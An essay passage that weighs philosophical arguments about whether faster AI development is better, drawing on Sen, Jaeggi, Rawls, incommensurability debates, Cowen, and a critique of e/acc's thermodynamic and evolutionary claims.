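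The essay is a little unfair to Andreessen, who does name some ends, such as flourishing through excellence. But even if he values building for its own sake, as plenty of engineers and carpenters seem to, that respectable view is a poor argument for acceleration. Playing a sonata twice as fast doesn't make it twice as good. If the value lies in the activity, a programmer may even lose something when an AI system writes in a minute what she would have enjoyed working out over a week. The builders' enjoyment also gives other people no reason to accept the results of AI development, which they can't easily avoid.

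### Sen on mountains

A comparative often doesn't need a superlative, although Chesterton assumed that it does. Seven is more than five, even though there is no largest number. The economist Amartya Sen relies on a similar point in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). He thinks the traditional theory of justice has lost touch with practical realities, and he proposes comparing the options people actually have. openDemocracy's *Amartya Sen and Idea of Justice* describes two of his examples. Nobody needs to know about Mount Everest to find out whether Kilimanjaro is taller than Mount McKinley. And knowing that someone considers the *Mona Lisa* the most perfect picture in the world doesn't tell us whether she would rank a Picasso above a Van Gogh. So we don't need to know what is best to compare two other things, and knowing it may not help much.

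If Sen is right, an accelerationist doesn't have to describe a perfect future, only show that a world in which AI produces a cure in 2032 is better than one in which it does so in 2034. There is also a moral reason to leave the best future undefined. Wilkinson (2025), in the doctoral thesis *On Progress*, recalls Isaiah Berlin's warning that people who believe in an attainable final solution to human problems will think any sacrifice is justified to reach it. Anyone who expects AI to bring a near-perfect world could use that hope to excuse almost any harm.

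But we can compare Kilimanjaro and McKinley without reference to Everest, as in Sen's example, only because we can measure both by height. Kilimanjaro is about 5,900 metres tall and McKinley about 6,200. If someone asked which was the better mountain, a climber and a botanist might disagree, and each would have to explain what they were ranking the mountains by. The working paper *Sen's Modest Justice* separates theories of ideal social arrangements from theories of values, and the same distinction applies here. Sen can do without an ideal arrangement, but he still needs values to judge one arrangement more just than another. He would presumably agree, since his complaint is about starting from a perfect society.

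Sen's method works better for some comparisons than for others. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) agrees with him that philosophers have given ideal theory too much priority. It objects that blatant, easily remedied injustices are a misleading sample, because every theory of justice condemns them. Comparing two types of welfare state is much harder. Uses of AI vary in the same way. If a program finds tumours that radiologists miss and leaves nobody worse off, it is an improvement by almost any standard. If AI makes a country richer but also lets its government read everyone's messages, people have to decide how much privacy matters, and Sen's mountain analogy doesn't help them do that.

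A distant goal is also useful because a series of improvements can end far short of the best outcome. A walker in fog who always steps uphill may likewise end up on a hill much lower than the mountain across the valley. This matters little if the steps can be reversed. But if nobody can undo the introduction of a technology, even an improvement may rule out a better outcome. An accelerationist who relies on Sen therefore needs some reason to think that AI's effects are reversible, or some idea of where AI development is leading.

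### Progress away from problems

In *Précis*, a summary of her book *Progress and Regression*, the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi (2025) tries to explain progress without a goal. She follows another philosopher, Philip Kitcher, in understanding progress as movement away from a problem more than movement towards a goal. People solve the problem in front of them, and the solution creates further problems. Whoever developed the first punch-card systems wasn't trying to build a laptop, and Jaeggi says that medieval Europeans brewed beer because clean drinking water was scarce. This differs from how people tend to imagine progress, as a hike in which each kilometre brings the summit closer.

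Jaeggi concludes that we understand what is good only once we understand progress, and she calls this the primacy of progress over the good. She quotes Kitcher's similar claim that ethical truth is "what you get by making progressive steps". Most people assume the reverse, that we first work out what is good and then measure progress by it. If Jaeggi is right, Chesterton's monk should have begun with what was wrong with the lamp-post rather than with the value of light.

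This seems to suit the accelerationists, who pride themselves on solving problems, but Jaeggi doesn't count every solved problem as progress. In her example, the rains fail in a farming society and people starve. Hunger is a first-order problem. If droughts come regularly and the society still builds no storage for grain, something is preventing it from responding, and she calls that a second-order problem. Social progress happens when a society overcomes second-order problems, or, as she puts it, when it has learned to learn, and regression happens when something blocks that learning.

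She adds that if she woke up able to fly, it would be strange to say she had made progress in flying, because she wouldn't have learned anything. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that gave doctors a cure nobody understood would not have produced progress in her sense. A dying patient would still be right to take the cure, so either progress has to include some benefits gained without learning, or some things matter more than progress.

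Jaeggi's causal claims also give some support to the optimists' hope that AI will improve more than productivity. She thinks technical and social progress are connected, though she grants that the discovery of penicillin didn't guarantee that everyone could get it. In her account, the fall in child mortality helped make family relationships closer, and the printing press made possible the public debate on which modern democracies depend.

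The theory still doesn't remove the need for a standard. To call something a problem is to judge that it is worse than it could or should be, and people judge differently. Soziopolis' *Was ist Fortschritt* observes that the abolition of slavery was progress for slaves but meant a loss of power and privilege for slaveholders, who could therefore call it a problem. Almost everyone now thinks that the slaveholders' complaint deserved little or no weight, but that is a moral judgment that nobody could reach by counting solved problems.

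Jaeggi accepts part of this. She says that a society's norms already shape the problems it faces, and that her theory still implies a normative direction, in which things change for the better or for the worse. She measures progress by the quality of the learning. But a secret police force could learn from every failure to catch a dissident, and could even improve the way it learns. Jaeggi might answer that a state that silences its critics blocks its own learning. This is often true, but if such a state did learn well, its prisoners would be no better off. She also says that advances in production aren't progress if they don't go well for individuals or for the world. That seems right, and judging whether they go well requires a standard of better and worse.

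Some of Jaeggi's critics reach similar conclusions. Wilkinson rejects both Jaeggi's and Kitcher's accounts and calls their treatment of ends indeterminate and uncritical. Suttner, in *After Progress and Before*, objects that when Jaeggi says the contradictions of progress affect only some forms of it, she is merely claiming that her own idea of progress is more relevant than others.

Jaeggi and Kitcher do show that people can revise their standards as they go. Jaeggi's son finds it hard to imagine a time when teachers could legally beat children, although many people at the time thought it was good for the children. People could call the end of the beatings progress without foreseeing every such change.

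Jaeggi's theory also makes the pace of AI development harder to defend. Suppose courts need five years to settle who is liable for a faulty AI diagnosis, and hospitals replace their diagnostic systems every six months. Each new system might be more accurate than the last while the institutions that deal with its mistakes fall further behind. On this theory, faster AI would make things worse in that important respect.

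### Abundance as a means to any end

Liberals have a different way to avoid arguing about ultimate ends. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described primary goods, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth, which a rational person would want whatever else she wanted. An accelerationist can use the same idea to defend abundance. A nun and a gambler disagree about how to live, but both can use antibiotics and money. If AI produces more wealth and knowledge, each can pursue her own ends more effectively, and nobody has to decide whose ends are better.

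Andreessen relies on this idea when he says that abundance opens up choices about how to live. The New Atlantis quotes Spaemann, who describes the modern idea of progress as an "expansion of options" and connects its breadth with its lack of content. The lack of content is an advantage for a liberal, since people with very different beliefs can support the same policy. This idea of progress also supplies a kind of standard, that more means are better than fewer. That standard works well for literacy, electric light or a cheap vaccine.

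However, means can serve bad purposes as well as good ones. The essay *Is Progress Real* complains that we "repeatedly enlarge our instrumentalities without improving our purposes". A program that helps a chemist design medicines might also help a murderer design a poison, so whether it makes people better off depends on who uses it and for what. An accelerationist can answer that most people have decent purposes and that the law can restrain the rest. That may well be true, but it is a claim about people and laws, and it could hold for one AI system and fail for another.

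The reply from all-purpose means also assumes that a new technology adds options without removing old ones. If every life that was open to people before is still open afterwards, and the new options do no harm, people can call the change an improvement without ranking the lives. If some of the old lives are no longer possible, people have to compare what was lost with what is new. Counting the options won't settle that, because a hundred new kinds of video game may not make up for one lost way of raising children.

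The New Atlantis gives the example of farming. Progressives say the Green Revolution solved the world's problem of starvation. A farmer might reply that industrial farming has made tending the land feel like factory work and left rural communities lifeless. A higher income won't buy back the life he wanted, because that life required neighbours who farmed as he did.

Andreessen's allies could answer that many people left the land gladly, and that a rich society can afford to subsidise small farms if it values them. Both points are good, and few people would bring back famine to save a village. But anyone who says this has judged that food matters more than that kind of community. That judgment is surely correct, yet it ranks ends, which the appeal to all-purpose means was supposed to make unnecessary.

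Rawls's own list of primary goods contains a similar conflict. It includes the social bases of self-respect, and he thought self-respect was perhaps the most important primary good. An illustrator whose work nobody will pay for, because AI does it for almost nothing, might receive a generous income from the state and still feel useless, leaving her with more of one primary good and less of another. Rawls also didn't think a just society has to be very rich, so his view fits poorly with the case for as much growth as possible.

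Technology can also change what people want. The New Atlantis' *H.G. Wells*, a post about Wells's idea of progress, asks whether a generation raised with phones in hand is better off than the one before. Each generation judges by its own standard. Older people doubt it because they have different ideas of friendship, while later generations will wonder how anyone put up with such clumsy devices. Chesterton likewise says in *Orthodoxy*, in a line quoted in the Society of G.K. Chesterton's *The Cult of Progress*, that progress should mean changing the world to fit the vision, but "instead we are always changing the vision".

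Suppose a lonely man of twenty wants friends and starts talking to an AI companion every evening. At twenty-five he no longer wants friends and says he is content. The technology has failed him if we judge by his wishes at twenty, but succeeded if we judge by his wishes at twenty-five. Even if it gave him better means to his ends, we still have to decide which ends count. If we always judge by the later wishes, any product that makes people want it is a success, and we are like Lewis's traveller, who calls wherever he ends up his destination. But we can't always judge by the earlier wishes either, because then nobody could benefit from learning to love music that once bored them.

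People who want to slow AI down face the same difficulties, because delay also closes off ways of life and shapes what people come to want. A woman with motor neurone disease might have lived another thirty years if a treatment had arrived in time. To weigh those years against what the farmer or the illustrator lost, we need a standard that covers all three, and adding to the list of useful means doesn't provide one.

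## Whether unlike goods can be ranked at all

Even if people agreed that a standard should cover longer life, income, meaningful work, self-government and safety, faster AI development could raise some of these goods and lower others. It would then be better overall only if the gains outweighed the losses, and some philosophers think there is sometimes no truth about whether they do.

### When neither future is better

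Philosophers call such options incommensurable. The term comes from Greek geometry, where no ratio of whole numbers expresses the length of a square's diagonal relative to its side. The diagonal is still longer than the side, but the philosopher Joseph Raz used the term in a stronger sense in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), trace the current debate to his work.

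Raz argues that two options need not be equal just because neither is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains his example of someone who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist and thinks neither career is better. If the careers were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career, say one with another £500 a year, would be better than the musical one. But the extra £500 doesn't seem to make the legal career better. The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument.

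The same argument applies to the pace of AI. In a hypothetical fast future, treatments for Alzheimer's disease and several cancers arrive in 2035, but AI does most jobs, and half of adults have no paid work and live on a state income. In the slow future, the treatments arrive in 2045, and nearly everyone who wants worthwhile work has it. Income, self-government and safety are the same in both.

1. Someone who has thought hard about both futures judges that neither is better.
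2. In a third future, "fast-plus", everything is as in the fast future except that the treatments arrive a day earlier. Fast-plus is better than fast, because some people live who would have died and nobody loses anything.
3. Fast-plus still isn't better than slow. If ten years of earlier treatment didn't decide the question, one more day won't.
4. If fast and slow were equally good, anything better than fast would also be better than slow.
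5. So fast and slow are not equally good. Since neither is better, they are incommensurable.

No assignment of a single number to each future fits all the judgments in the argument. If V(fast) and V(slow) differ, one future is better. If they are equal, V(fast-plus) has to be greater than V(slow), just as adding a pinch of flour to one of two bags that balance exactly tips the scale. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to compare a fast and a slow course by adding up values multiplied by probabilities, because that calculation requires a single number for each future.

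The argument is compatible with ranking health against work in some cases. If the treatments came fifty years sooner and only a thousand jobs were lost, the fast future would clearly be better. Whether two options are incommensurable depends on how much of each good they contain. A reader who is certain that ten years of treatment matter more than any amount of lost work will reject step 1, and nothing in the argument should change her mind.

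Other philosophers say that one of the futures is better but we can't tell which. Ignorance often does explain why a choice is hard, since people rarely know, for instance, how a career will turn out. But the example stipulates the relevant facts about both futures, so what we don't know would have to be a moral fact. Derek Parfit, who thought many comparisons of value are imprecise, held that the imprecision is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts".

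### On a par, or merely vague

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that two things can be "on a par" as well as better, worse or equally good. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal, but we can still compare them. She also insists that every comparison is made in some respect. The fast future is better for health, so the hard question is how the two futures compare as societies to live in.

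To show that unlike goods are comparable, Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last, running from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. She thinks a small difference in one dimension can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. The same reasoning applies to AI. A future in which half of adults lose their work and the treatments come only a day sooner is clearly worse than the slow one. If we bring the treatments forward one day at a time until we reach the fast future, every future along the way, including the fast one, remains comparable with the slow one.

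Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that Chang's argument resembles an ancient puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, yet if we keep removing grains, no heap is left. Elson argues that "comparable" is vague in the way "heap" is, and that Chang's argument relies on this vagueness.

John Broome, writing in the volume edited by Andersson and Herlitz, thinks vagueness explains the whole phenomenon. Some men are neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, and he argues that "better" has borderline cases too. On the account of vagueness he uses, a vague word has many possible precise meanings, and a statement is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. The precise meanings of "better" might differ slightly in how much importance they give to work. The fast future is better on some of these meanings and worse on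 others, so it is neither definitely better nor definitely worse. Bringing the treatments forward by a day changes the result on very few of them, if any, which explains why small improvements don't settle the ranking.

Broome once relied on the collapsing principle. If *X* is definitely not better than *Y*, the principle says that *Y* is definitely better than *X*, unless *Y* is also definitely not better than *X*. He now accepts a counterexample from Elson, who prefers any large country to any small one for his holidays but otherwise doesn't care about size. Ireland is small and France is borderline large, so Ireland is definitely not better than France, but France is not definitely not better than Ireland. The principle then implies that France is definitely better, and so definitely large, which it isn't. But the vagueness view doesn't depend on the principle, and Elson defends the view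 without it in *Incommensurability as vagueness* (2017). Gustafsson (2013) similarly argues that the small-improvement argument fails if some of its comparisons are indeterminate.

Chang replies, in the same volume as Broome's chapter, that we can settle a vague question by decree. If a club for bald men admits anyone with fewer than a thousand hairs, no question remains about whether a man with 900 counts as bald. But if a minister defined "better" by a measure on which the fast future scores higher, people would still want to know whether that future was better. She denies that they would ask only because the stakes are high, since a teacher who arbitrarily declares one child's finger painting more beautiful than another's hasn't settled that question either.

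This seems to be a difficulty for Broome, though he could say that choosing a precise meaning of "better" amounts to choosing how much weight to give work compared with health. People who disagree about that will still disagree after the minister's decree. The accelerationist has much the same problem whoever is right, because it isn't definitely true that the fast future is better if the two futures are incomparable, on a par or a borderline case.

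### Cowen's answer: a large enough gain

Cowen replies that enough sustained growth makes most disputes over value unimportant. Comment's *The Elusive Common Good* summarises his reasoning as the claim that growth promotes many values that rise together. Nobody has to weigh one good against another if they all rise, and nearly everyone will weigh them the same way if most rise a great deal and one falls slightly.

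This is a good answer to the worry that any ranking of societies is arbitrary. It works less well for the two futures above, because the kinder workplaces he expects wealth to bring are no use to someone without a job. The answer also depends on the size of the gain. If AI adds only one point to annual growth, a year's delay costs later generations about 1 per cent of their income, which is too small a difference to decide between incommensurable options.

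An accelerationist could reply that AI will raise growth by far more than one point. If growth rose from 2 to 10 per cent, a ten-year delay would leave people less than half as rich as they would otherwise have been at the same date, for as long as the faster growth lasted. A gain that large might well settle the question for most people. Cowen's answer therefore depends on the economic forecast behind it.

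Compounding also widens disagreements about how to weight the goods in Wealth Plus, Cowen's broad measure of what a society produces. Saverocity points out that if two people weight the environment differently, their estimates move further apart every year. It is also harder to know whether the goods will keep rising together in the distant future. The philosopher Agnes Callard, replying to Cowen in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2019), compares helping people far in the future to buying a present for a teenager you last met as a toddler.

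Joshua Kim, a sociologist at Dartmouth College, presses Cowen in the same exchange to say which trade-offs he would accept. Kim wants more public money for community colleges and a minimum wage of about $15 an hour, and he would give up some growth for them. He asks why he should support policies that make his grandchildren richer still when they will probably be much richer than he is anyway. Cowen answers that wise spending on education also raises growth, so the conflict is smaller than Kim thinks. That may be true of education, but it leaves open what to do when growth and another good do conflict.

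Cowen's rule that absolute rights come before growth would settle some of these conflicts. If self-government is such a right, no amount of income could justify losing it. Few people think anyone has an inviolable right to meaningful work, so meaningful work would still have to be weighed against growth. Cowen accounts for safety by requiring that growth be sustainable, but according to the Cato Institute review, he leaves "sustainable" largely undefined.

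### Putting a price on each good

Economists can compare goods that don't rise together by asking how much people would pay for each one, or inferring it from their choices, and adding up the amounts. If patients would pay more in total to have a treatment a year sooner than workers would pay to keep their jobs for that year, the faster course ranks higher.

There are good arguments for putting a price on unlike goods. Governments have to choose between hospitals and roads whether or not philosophers can rank them, and a price lets people inspect the choice. The price is also based on the wishes of the people affected, whereas an official might have relied on his own.

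But adding up what people would pay gives more weight to the rich. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million patients earning $100,000 a year would each pay $2,000 to get a treatment a year sooner, while ten million workers earning $5,000 would each pay $150 to keep their jobs for that year. The patients' total is $2 billion and the workers' is $1.5 billion, which favours faster development. Yet there are ten times as many workers, and each would give up 3 per cent of her income, compared with 2 per cent for each patient.

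Economists can correct for this by counting a poor person's dollar as more than a rich person's. If they weight each dollar in inverse proportion to income, a worker's dollar counts twenty times as much as a patient's, the workers' total becomes $30 billion, and the slower course comes out well ahead. The weights are a moral judgment about how much more a dollar matters to a poor person. Many people would accept that judgment, but economists have to make it before they can add up the totals.

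The bias can also favour delay. A family in a poor village can offer only a few dollars for a malaria treatment that AI might help discover, while lawyers in rich countries would pay thousands to keep AI out of their offices. Unweighted willingness to pay would favour the lawyers, and accelerationists would be right to object.

The value people put on something also depends on whether they are asked what they would pay to keep it or what they would accept to give it up. A translator who earns $40,000 a year might pay $10,000 to keep her work but demand $400,000 to give it up. The lower figure is relevant if AI companies are entitled to replace her and she has to pay them not to, and the higher one if she is entitled to the work and they have to pay her to give it up. The economist must therefore decide who is entitled to what before choosing a figure.

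Some people also refuse to name a price. Raz describes someone who is indignant when offered a large sum to leave his spouse for a month. Raz thinks refusing such a trade is part of what it takes to have that kind of relationship. He doesn't think the refusal shows that companionship is worth more than money, since a person who took the money wouldn't be acting against reason. Chang objects that this account makes incommensurability depend on social conventions. Still, many citizens feel the same way about selling a vote, and an economist who left out their refusals would be estimating the value of self-government only from the people who care about it least.

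Inferring prices from choices avoids asking awkward questions, but *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) identifies a further problem, in a discussion of training AI on human preferences. When a person chooses a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona, the record of her choice is the same whether she preferred Lisbon, found the two incommensurable and just picked one, or talked herself into a preference while deciding. An economist who sees a woman take an interesting job that pays $5,000 a year less than a dull one will conclude that the more interesting work is worth at least that much to her, even if she couldn't rank the jobs and simply had to take one.

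### Ranking only the clear cases

Sen's approach asks for less. He accepts a partial ranking, which puts one option above another only when every reasonable way of weighting the goods agrees, and otherwise leaves the two unranked. For *n* goods, the fast course ranks above the slow one if

*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ > 0

for every reasonable set of weights *w*, where each *d* is how much the fast course adds to a good or takes away from it.

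Suppose that health and work are the only goods to consider, that their weights add up to 1, and that reasonable people give health a weight between 0.3 and 0.7. The scores below are invented.

| What the faster course does | Health | Work | Faster is better if health's weight is above | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brings cures much sooner, many lose work | +6 | −4 | 0.40 | Unranked |
| Same, with effective retraining | +6 | −2 | 0.25 | Faster is better |
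| Brings cures slightly sooner, many lose work | +1 | −4 | 0.80 | Slower is better |

An accelerationist who can't win the argument over how much weight each good deserves can therefore sometimes avoid it by improving the proposal. Adding retraining makes the fast course better than the slower one, when before neither ranked above the other, and people who disagree about the importance of work can all support the improved proposal.

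A partial ranking can also settle some choices between gambles. Suppose a recession and a boom are equally likely. One party would choose the fast course in a recession and the slow course in a boom, its rival would do the opposite, and the first party would run either course slightly better. In a recession, voters can't rank the first party's slightly improved fast future against its rival's slow one, and in a boom they can't rank its slightly improved slow future against the rival's fast one. But every weighting favours the first party overall, because it offers the same two futures with the same chances, only improved. The philosopher Caspar Hare argues that we should take the improved gamble in a case with this structure, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes.

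It is hard to decide which weights are reasonable. If the range allows one person to give work no weight and another to give health none, only proposals that harm neither good will rank above the alternative. If the range is very narrow, whoever chose it has settled the dispute in advance. Sen would leave the range to public discussion, which at least puts the disagreement in the open but may end with a wide range and few rankings.

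People still have to act when they cannot rank their options. Under Sen's rule for choice, an option is justified if no available alternative is better. If faster and slower AI development are incommensurable, a government may therefore choose either. The rule does not settle who may choose. A clarinettist can pick her own career without consulting anyone, but a company that sets the pace of AI makes that choice for everyone else too.

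Repeated choices create another problem, because decisions that each seem permissible can together leave a country with a worse version of something it could have had. Suppose a government rejects a fast course with generous retraining and chooses a slow one. Two years later it switches to a fast course, but the money for retraining has gone. Broome, whose own example is a student deciding whether to stay with his mother or join the Free French Forces, thinks at least one such decision must have been wrong, even if there is no answer to which. Chang thinks there may be nothing to regret, since changing direction, even at a loss, is part of running one's own life. That is easier to accept about a woman who leaves banking for design than about a government, because when the government changes direction, other people lose the retraining.

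### Two problems that look similar

Unlike goods can be hard to compare even when the gains and losses fall on the same person. A nurse with early Alzheimer's might be unable to say whether an earlier treatment would make up for losing the work she loves. Often the gains and losses fall on different people, as when a patient in Ohio gets the treatment and a translator in Manila loses her job. This raises a separate question of fairness, which can arise even when only one good is involved, for instance if a policy gives one person three more years of life and takes two from another.

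Cowen claims that nearly everyone is better off in a much richer society. This directly addresses the problem that gains and losses fall on different people, but it addresses incommensurability only if each person's own goods also rise together. Some economists say a policy is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. But unless somebody actually pays the translator, she is worse off, and even then money may not make up for what she lost.

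Uncertainty about which moral theory is right is different from incommensurability. Someone might be 60 per cent confident that only happiness matters and 40 per cent confident that achievement matters as well. If she believes that the true theory, whichever it is, ranks the fast and slow futures precisely, further argument could help her decide between the theories and so rank the futures. Someone who is certain that happiness and achievement both matter can still find the futures incommensurable, and more argument about which theory is right wouldn't help. People often find it hard to tell which position they are in, which is a reason to keep arguing for a while before concluding that two options can't be ranked.

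### Delay has to rank the same goods

This gives no advantage to people who want AI to come more slowly, because they also need to show that their course is better. Preserving work for one more day doesn't settle the comparison any more than getting treatments a day earlier does. Calling the slow course cautious doesn't show that it is better, since a patient who dies in 2040 for lack of a treatment has lost as much as she would have if recklessness had killed her.

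Advocates of delay might answer that any amount of safety is worth more than any amount of other goods. This would justify giving up every future medicine to lower the risk of an accident by one in a trillion. Hardly anyone lives that way, since most people will accept the risk of driving to see a friend. An accelerationist who gives saving lives the same absolute priority would likewise have to abolish every job that a machine could do with slightly fewer deaths.

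Any reasonable weighting would rank extinction below both the fast and the slow future, because it would end life, income, work, self-government and safety together. But the actual choice is between different risks of extinction, which must still be weighed against other goods. If a ten-year delay lowered the risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, people would have to decide how many lost years of treatment and how much lost income that reduction justified, and reasonable people could disagree.

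People who weigh safety and other goods differently would disagree less about measures that sacrifice little. A two-week security test before a powerful model's release delays any cure by very little, and if it has a fair chance of catching a dangerous fault, it will be justified under most weightings. A ten-year moratorium sacrifices far more of the other goods, so its supporters need either much better evidence that it would reduce the danger or an argument for giving safety a very high weight.

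## Physics and evolution as grounds for acceleration

Beff Jezos and bayeslord, the founders of e/acc, argue that the universe itself favours some futures over others. If it did, people might not have to decide trade-offs such as how many lost jobs a cure is worth. The argument begins with a theory of how life emerged and ends with advice about markets and AI.

1. Matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures energy from its surroundings and uses it to preserve and copy its own structure. Life began this way. They call the process dissipative adaptation and credit the physicist Jeremy England.
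2. By the same physics, the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy.
3. Things that copy themselves do more of this, so evolution is a special case.
4. Intelligence is a faster kind of adaptation, because it lets living things spot patterns that help them get resources.
5. Companies and states are larger organisms that compete for resources. Capitalism directs resources to the useful ones, so it is itself a form of intelligence.
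6. Central control reduces variation, and Fisher's theorem about natural selection implies that this slows adaptation.
7. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and help the process go faster.

Every step of the argument except the last describes the world, and the last is a recommendation about what people should do. The argument can therefore fail because the description is wrong or because the recommendation doesn't follow from it.

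### What Crooks and England showed

The laws that govern single molecules work equally well forwards and backwards, yet a broken egg never reassembles itself. In 1999 the chemist Crooks, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*, worked out how much less likely the reverse of a process is. His example is a gas in a cylinder whose walls stay at a constant temperature. Someone pushes in a piston at a steady rate, and later pulls it out again at the same rate. Then

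P_F(+ω) / P_R(−ω) = e^ω

Here ω is the total entropy produced in the gas and its surroundings, in units of Boltzmann's constant. P_F(+ω) is the probability that the compression produces that much entropy, P_R(−ω) is the probability that the expansion lowers total entropy by the same amount, and *e* is about 2.718. If ω is 10, the ratio is about 22,000. A breaking egg produces vastly more entropy than that, so nobody will ever see one mend.

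England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, applied similar reasoning to things that copy themselves. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, gives the general form of his result:

β⟨Q⟩ + ΔS + ln[π(II→I) / π(I→II)] ≥ 0

Suppose that state I is a broth with one bacterium in it and state II is the same broth with two.

- ⟨Q⟩ is the average heat that the broth and bacteria release as one bacterium becomes two.
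- β is 1/(k*T*), where k is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature.
- ΔS is the change in entropy inside the broth and bacteria, in units of k.
- π(I→II) is the probability of going from one bacterium to two in a given time.
- π(II→I) is the probability of going back, with one bacterium turning into food again.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

The first two terms add up to the total entropy produced, so the harder a copy is to undo, the more entropy it takes to make one.

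This has consequences that chemists can check. A certain RNA molecule copies itself in about an hour and lasts about four years. England calculates that it must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction supplies about 10. DNA would last around 30 million years, which raises the minimum to 16, so it couldn't copy itself that fast using the same reaction. The mathematical physicist Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, derived England's relation by a different method and judged that it rests on serious physical ideas.

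England's bound sets a minimum on the entropy a bacterium must produce to copy itself. It doesn't show that bacteria are likely to exist, or that matter which could produce more entropy will end up doing so.

The minimum may also be far too low to constrain living things. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, restates the bound as

Δs ≥ ln(*g*/δ)

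where Δs is the entropy produced per copy, *g* is the rate at which each replicator copies itself, and δ is the rate at which each one turns back into its original ingredients. Real bacteria don't decay like that. They die, at a rate of about one in 2,000 per generation, and leave different waste behind. If we use that death rate anyway, the bound requires at least 7.6 units of entropy per copy. England's own estimate of what a bacterium actually produces is 330 billion units, over 40 billion times as much. Kolchinsky also argues that no replicator could have fixed values of both *g* and δ. If it did, the entropy required per copy would keep rising with the number of replicators, and would eventually exceed what any real one produces.

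### Whether physics favours complex life

The claim that the universe favours futures with more energy capture compares one future with another. The Crooks relation compares a process only with its own reverse. As Marsh notes, crediting an anonymous referee, a path that is likelier than its reverse need not be likelier than other paths from the same starting point. For two detailed outcomes A and B that start from the same state, the comparison is

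P(A) / P(B) = [R(A) / R(B)] × e^(Q_A − Q_B)

where P is the probability of reaching an outcome, R is the probability of getting back from it to the start when everything runs in reverse, and Q is the heat released on the way, in units of k*T*. Suppose A releases 10 units more heat than B. That alone would make A about 22,000 times as likely. But if A is also a million times less likely to reverse, B ends up about 45 times as likely as A. Whether the outcome that releases more heat wins depends on the chemistry, and nobody can calculate the reverse probabilities for anything as complicated as a cell.

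England and his colleagues do claim a weaker tendency. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014) argues that matter driven by an outside source of energy should tend to pass through organised states that are unusually good at absorbing and releasing that energy. This adaptation should happen with or without self-replication or natural selection, so the argument covers many things that aren't alive and gives no special advantage to intelligence.

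Even this tendency has exceptions. Marsh describes a simulation by Kachman, Owen and England of a simple imaginary chemistry, in which the final states absorbed energy less well than the earlier ones. In 2015 England warned that a driven process sometimes ends in "a pile of broken shards", and that we can't generally assume dissipation keeps increasing. A reader quotes the passage under the LessWrong essay *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation*.

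The essay points out that the theory applies to a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings, and as far as we know, the universe has no surroundings. In a later comment, its author imagines a civilisation that uses all the energy of the Milky Way. To protect an inhabited planet, it steers away one of two black holes that would have merged nearby. By the author's calculation, this prevents more entropy than the civilisation has ever produced. If the universe favours whatever produces the most entropy, it should therefore favour black holes over people.

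Complex life is still unsurprising, because physics permits it and a steady supply of sunlight helps. But saying that physics permits complex life is much weaker than saying that physics "exponentially favors" it, and nothing in Crooks or England applies specifically to civilisations that build AI quickly.

### Fisher's theorem and regulation

The argument's case against regulation comes from the British statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher, who published his fundamental theorem of natural selection in 1930. The theorem concerns genetic variation, which offspring inherit. In the simple case of types that breed true and have fixed fitness, it implies that

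Δw̄ = Var(*w*) / w̄

where *w* is fitness (the average number of surviving offspring an individual leaves), w̄ is the population's mean fitness, Var(*w*) is the variance in fitness, and Δw̄ is the rise in the mean over one generation.

Suppose half a population has fitness 1.0 and the other half 1.2. The mean is 1.1, and each type is 0.1 away from it, so the variance is 0.1², or 0.01. In the next generation the fitter type makes up 0.6/1.1 of the population, or 54.5 per cent, and the mean rises to about 1.109. The increase of about 0.009 equals the variance divided by the original mean, 0.01/1.1. If every individual had started with fitness 1.1, the variance would have been zero and selection would not have changed the mean.

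Beff Jezos and bayeslord conclude from this that overregulating a technology suppresses variance and slows progress. This is partly sensible, since an industry whose firms must all do the same thing won't discover a better way. But the theorem holds the environment fixed, and firms change each other's environment.

The same numbers can describe two types of firm, where the fitter type saves money by dumping waste in a river that every firm uses. A clean firm's growth factor is 1.25 minus half the share of firms that dump, and a dumper's is 0.2 higher. If half of them dump, the factors are 1.0 and 1.2, as before. A year later the dumpers have 54.5 per cent of the market, as the theorem predicts, but the river is dirtier and mean growth has fallen from 1.1 to about 1.086. If every firm dumps, they all have a factor of 0.95 and are shrinking. A law against dumping would remove all the variance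 and give every firm a factor of 1.25.

This doesn't refute Fisher, who expected a worsening environment to offset much of the gain from selection. But it means we can't use his theorem to judge whether a particular rule helps, since that requires knowing what the rule prevents.

Fitness also measures how well something spreads, which may have little to do with its value. A scam that recruits new victims quickly is very fit. And selection uses up the variation it works on. If one firm drives out all its rivals, no variation between firms remains, and competition law may be needed to restore it.

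The theorem also assumes that the population survives its failures. When a bakery fails, its customers go to another bakery and other bakers learn from its mistakes. If an experiment with superintelligence killed everyone, there would be no next generation whose mean could rise. Markets may still outperform central planners for reasons involving people's knowledge and incentives, which Fisher's theorem does not cover.

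### From what happens to what should happen

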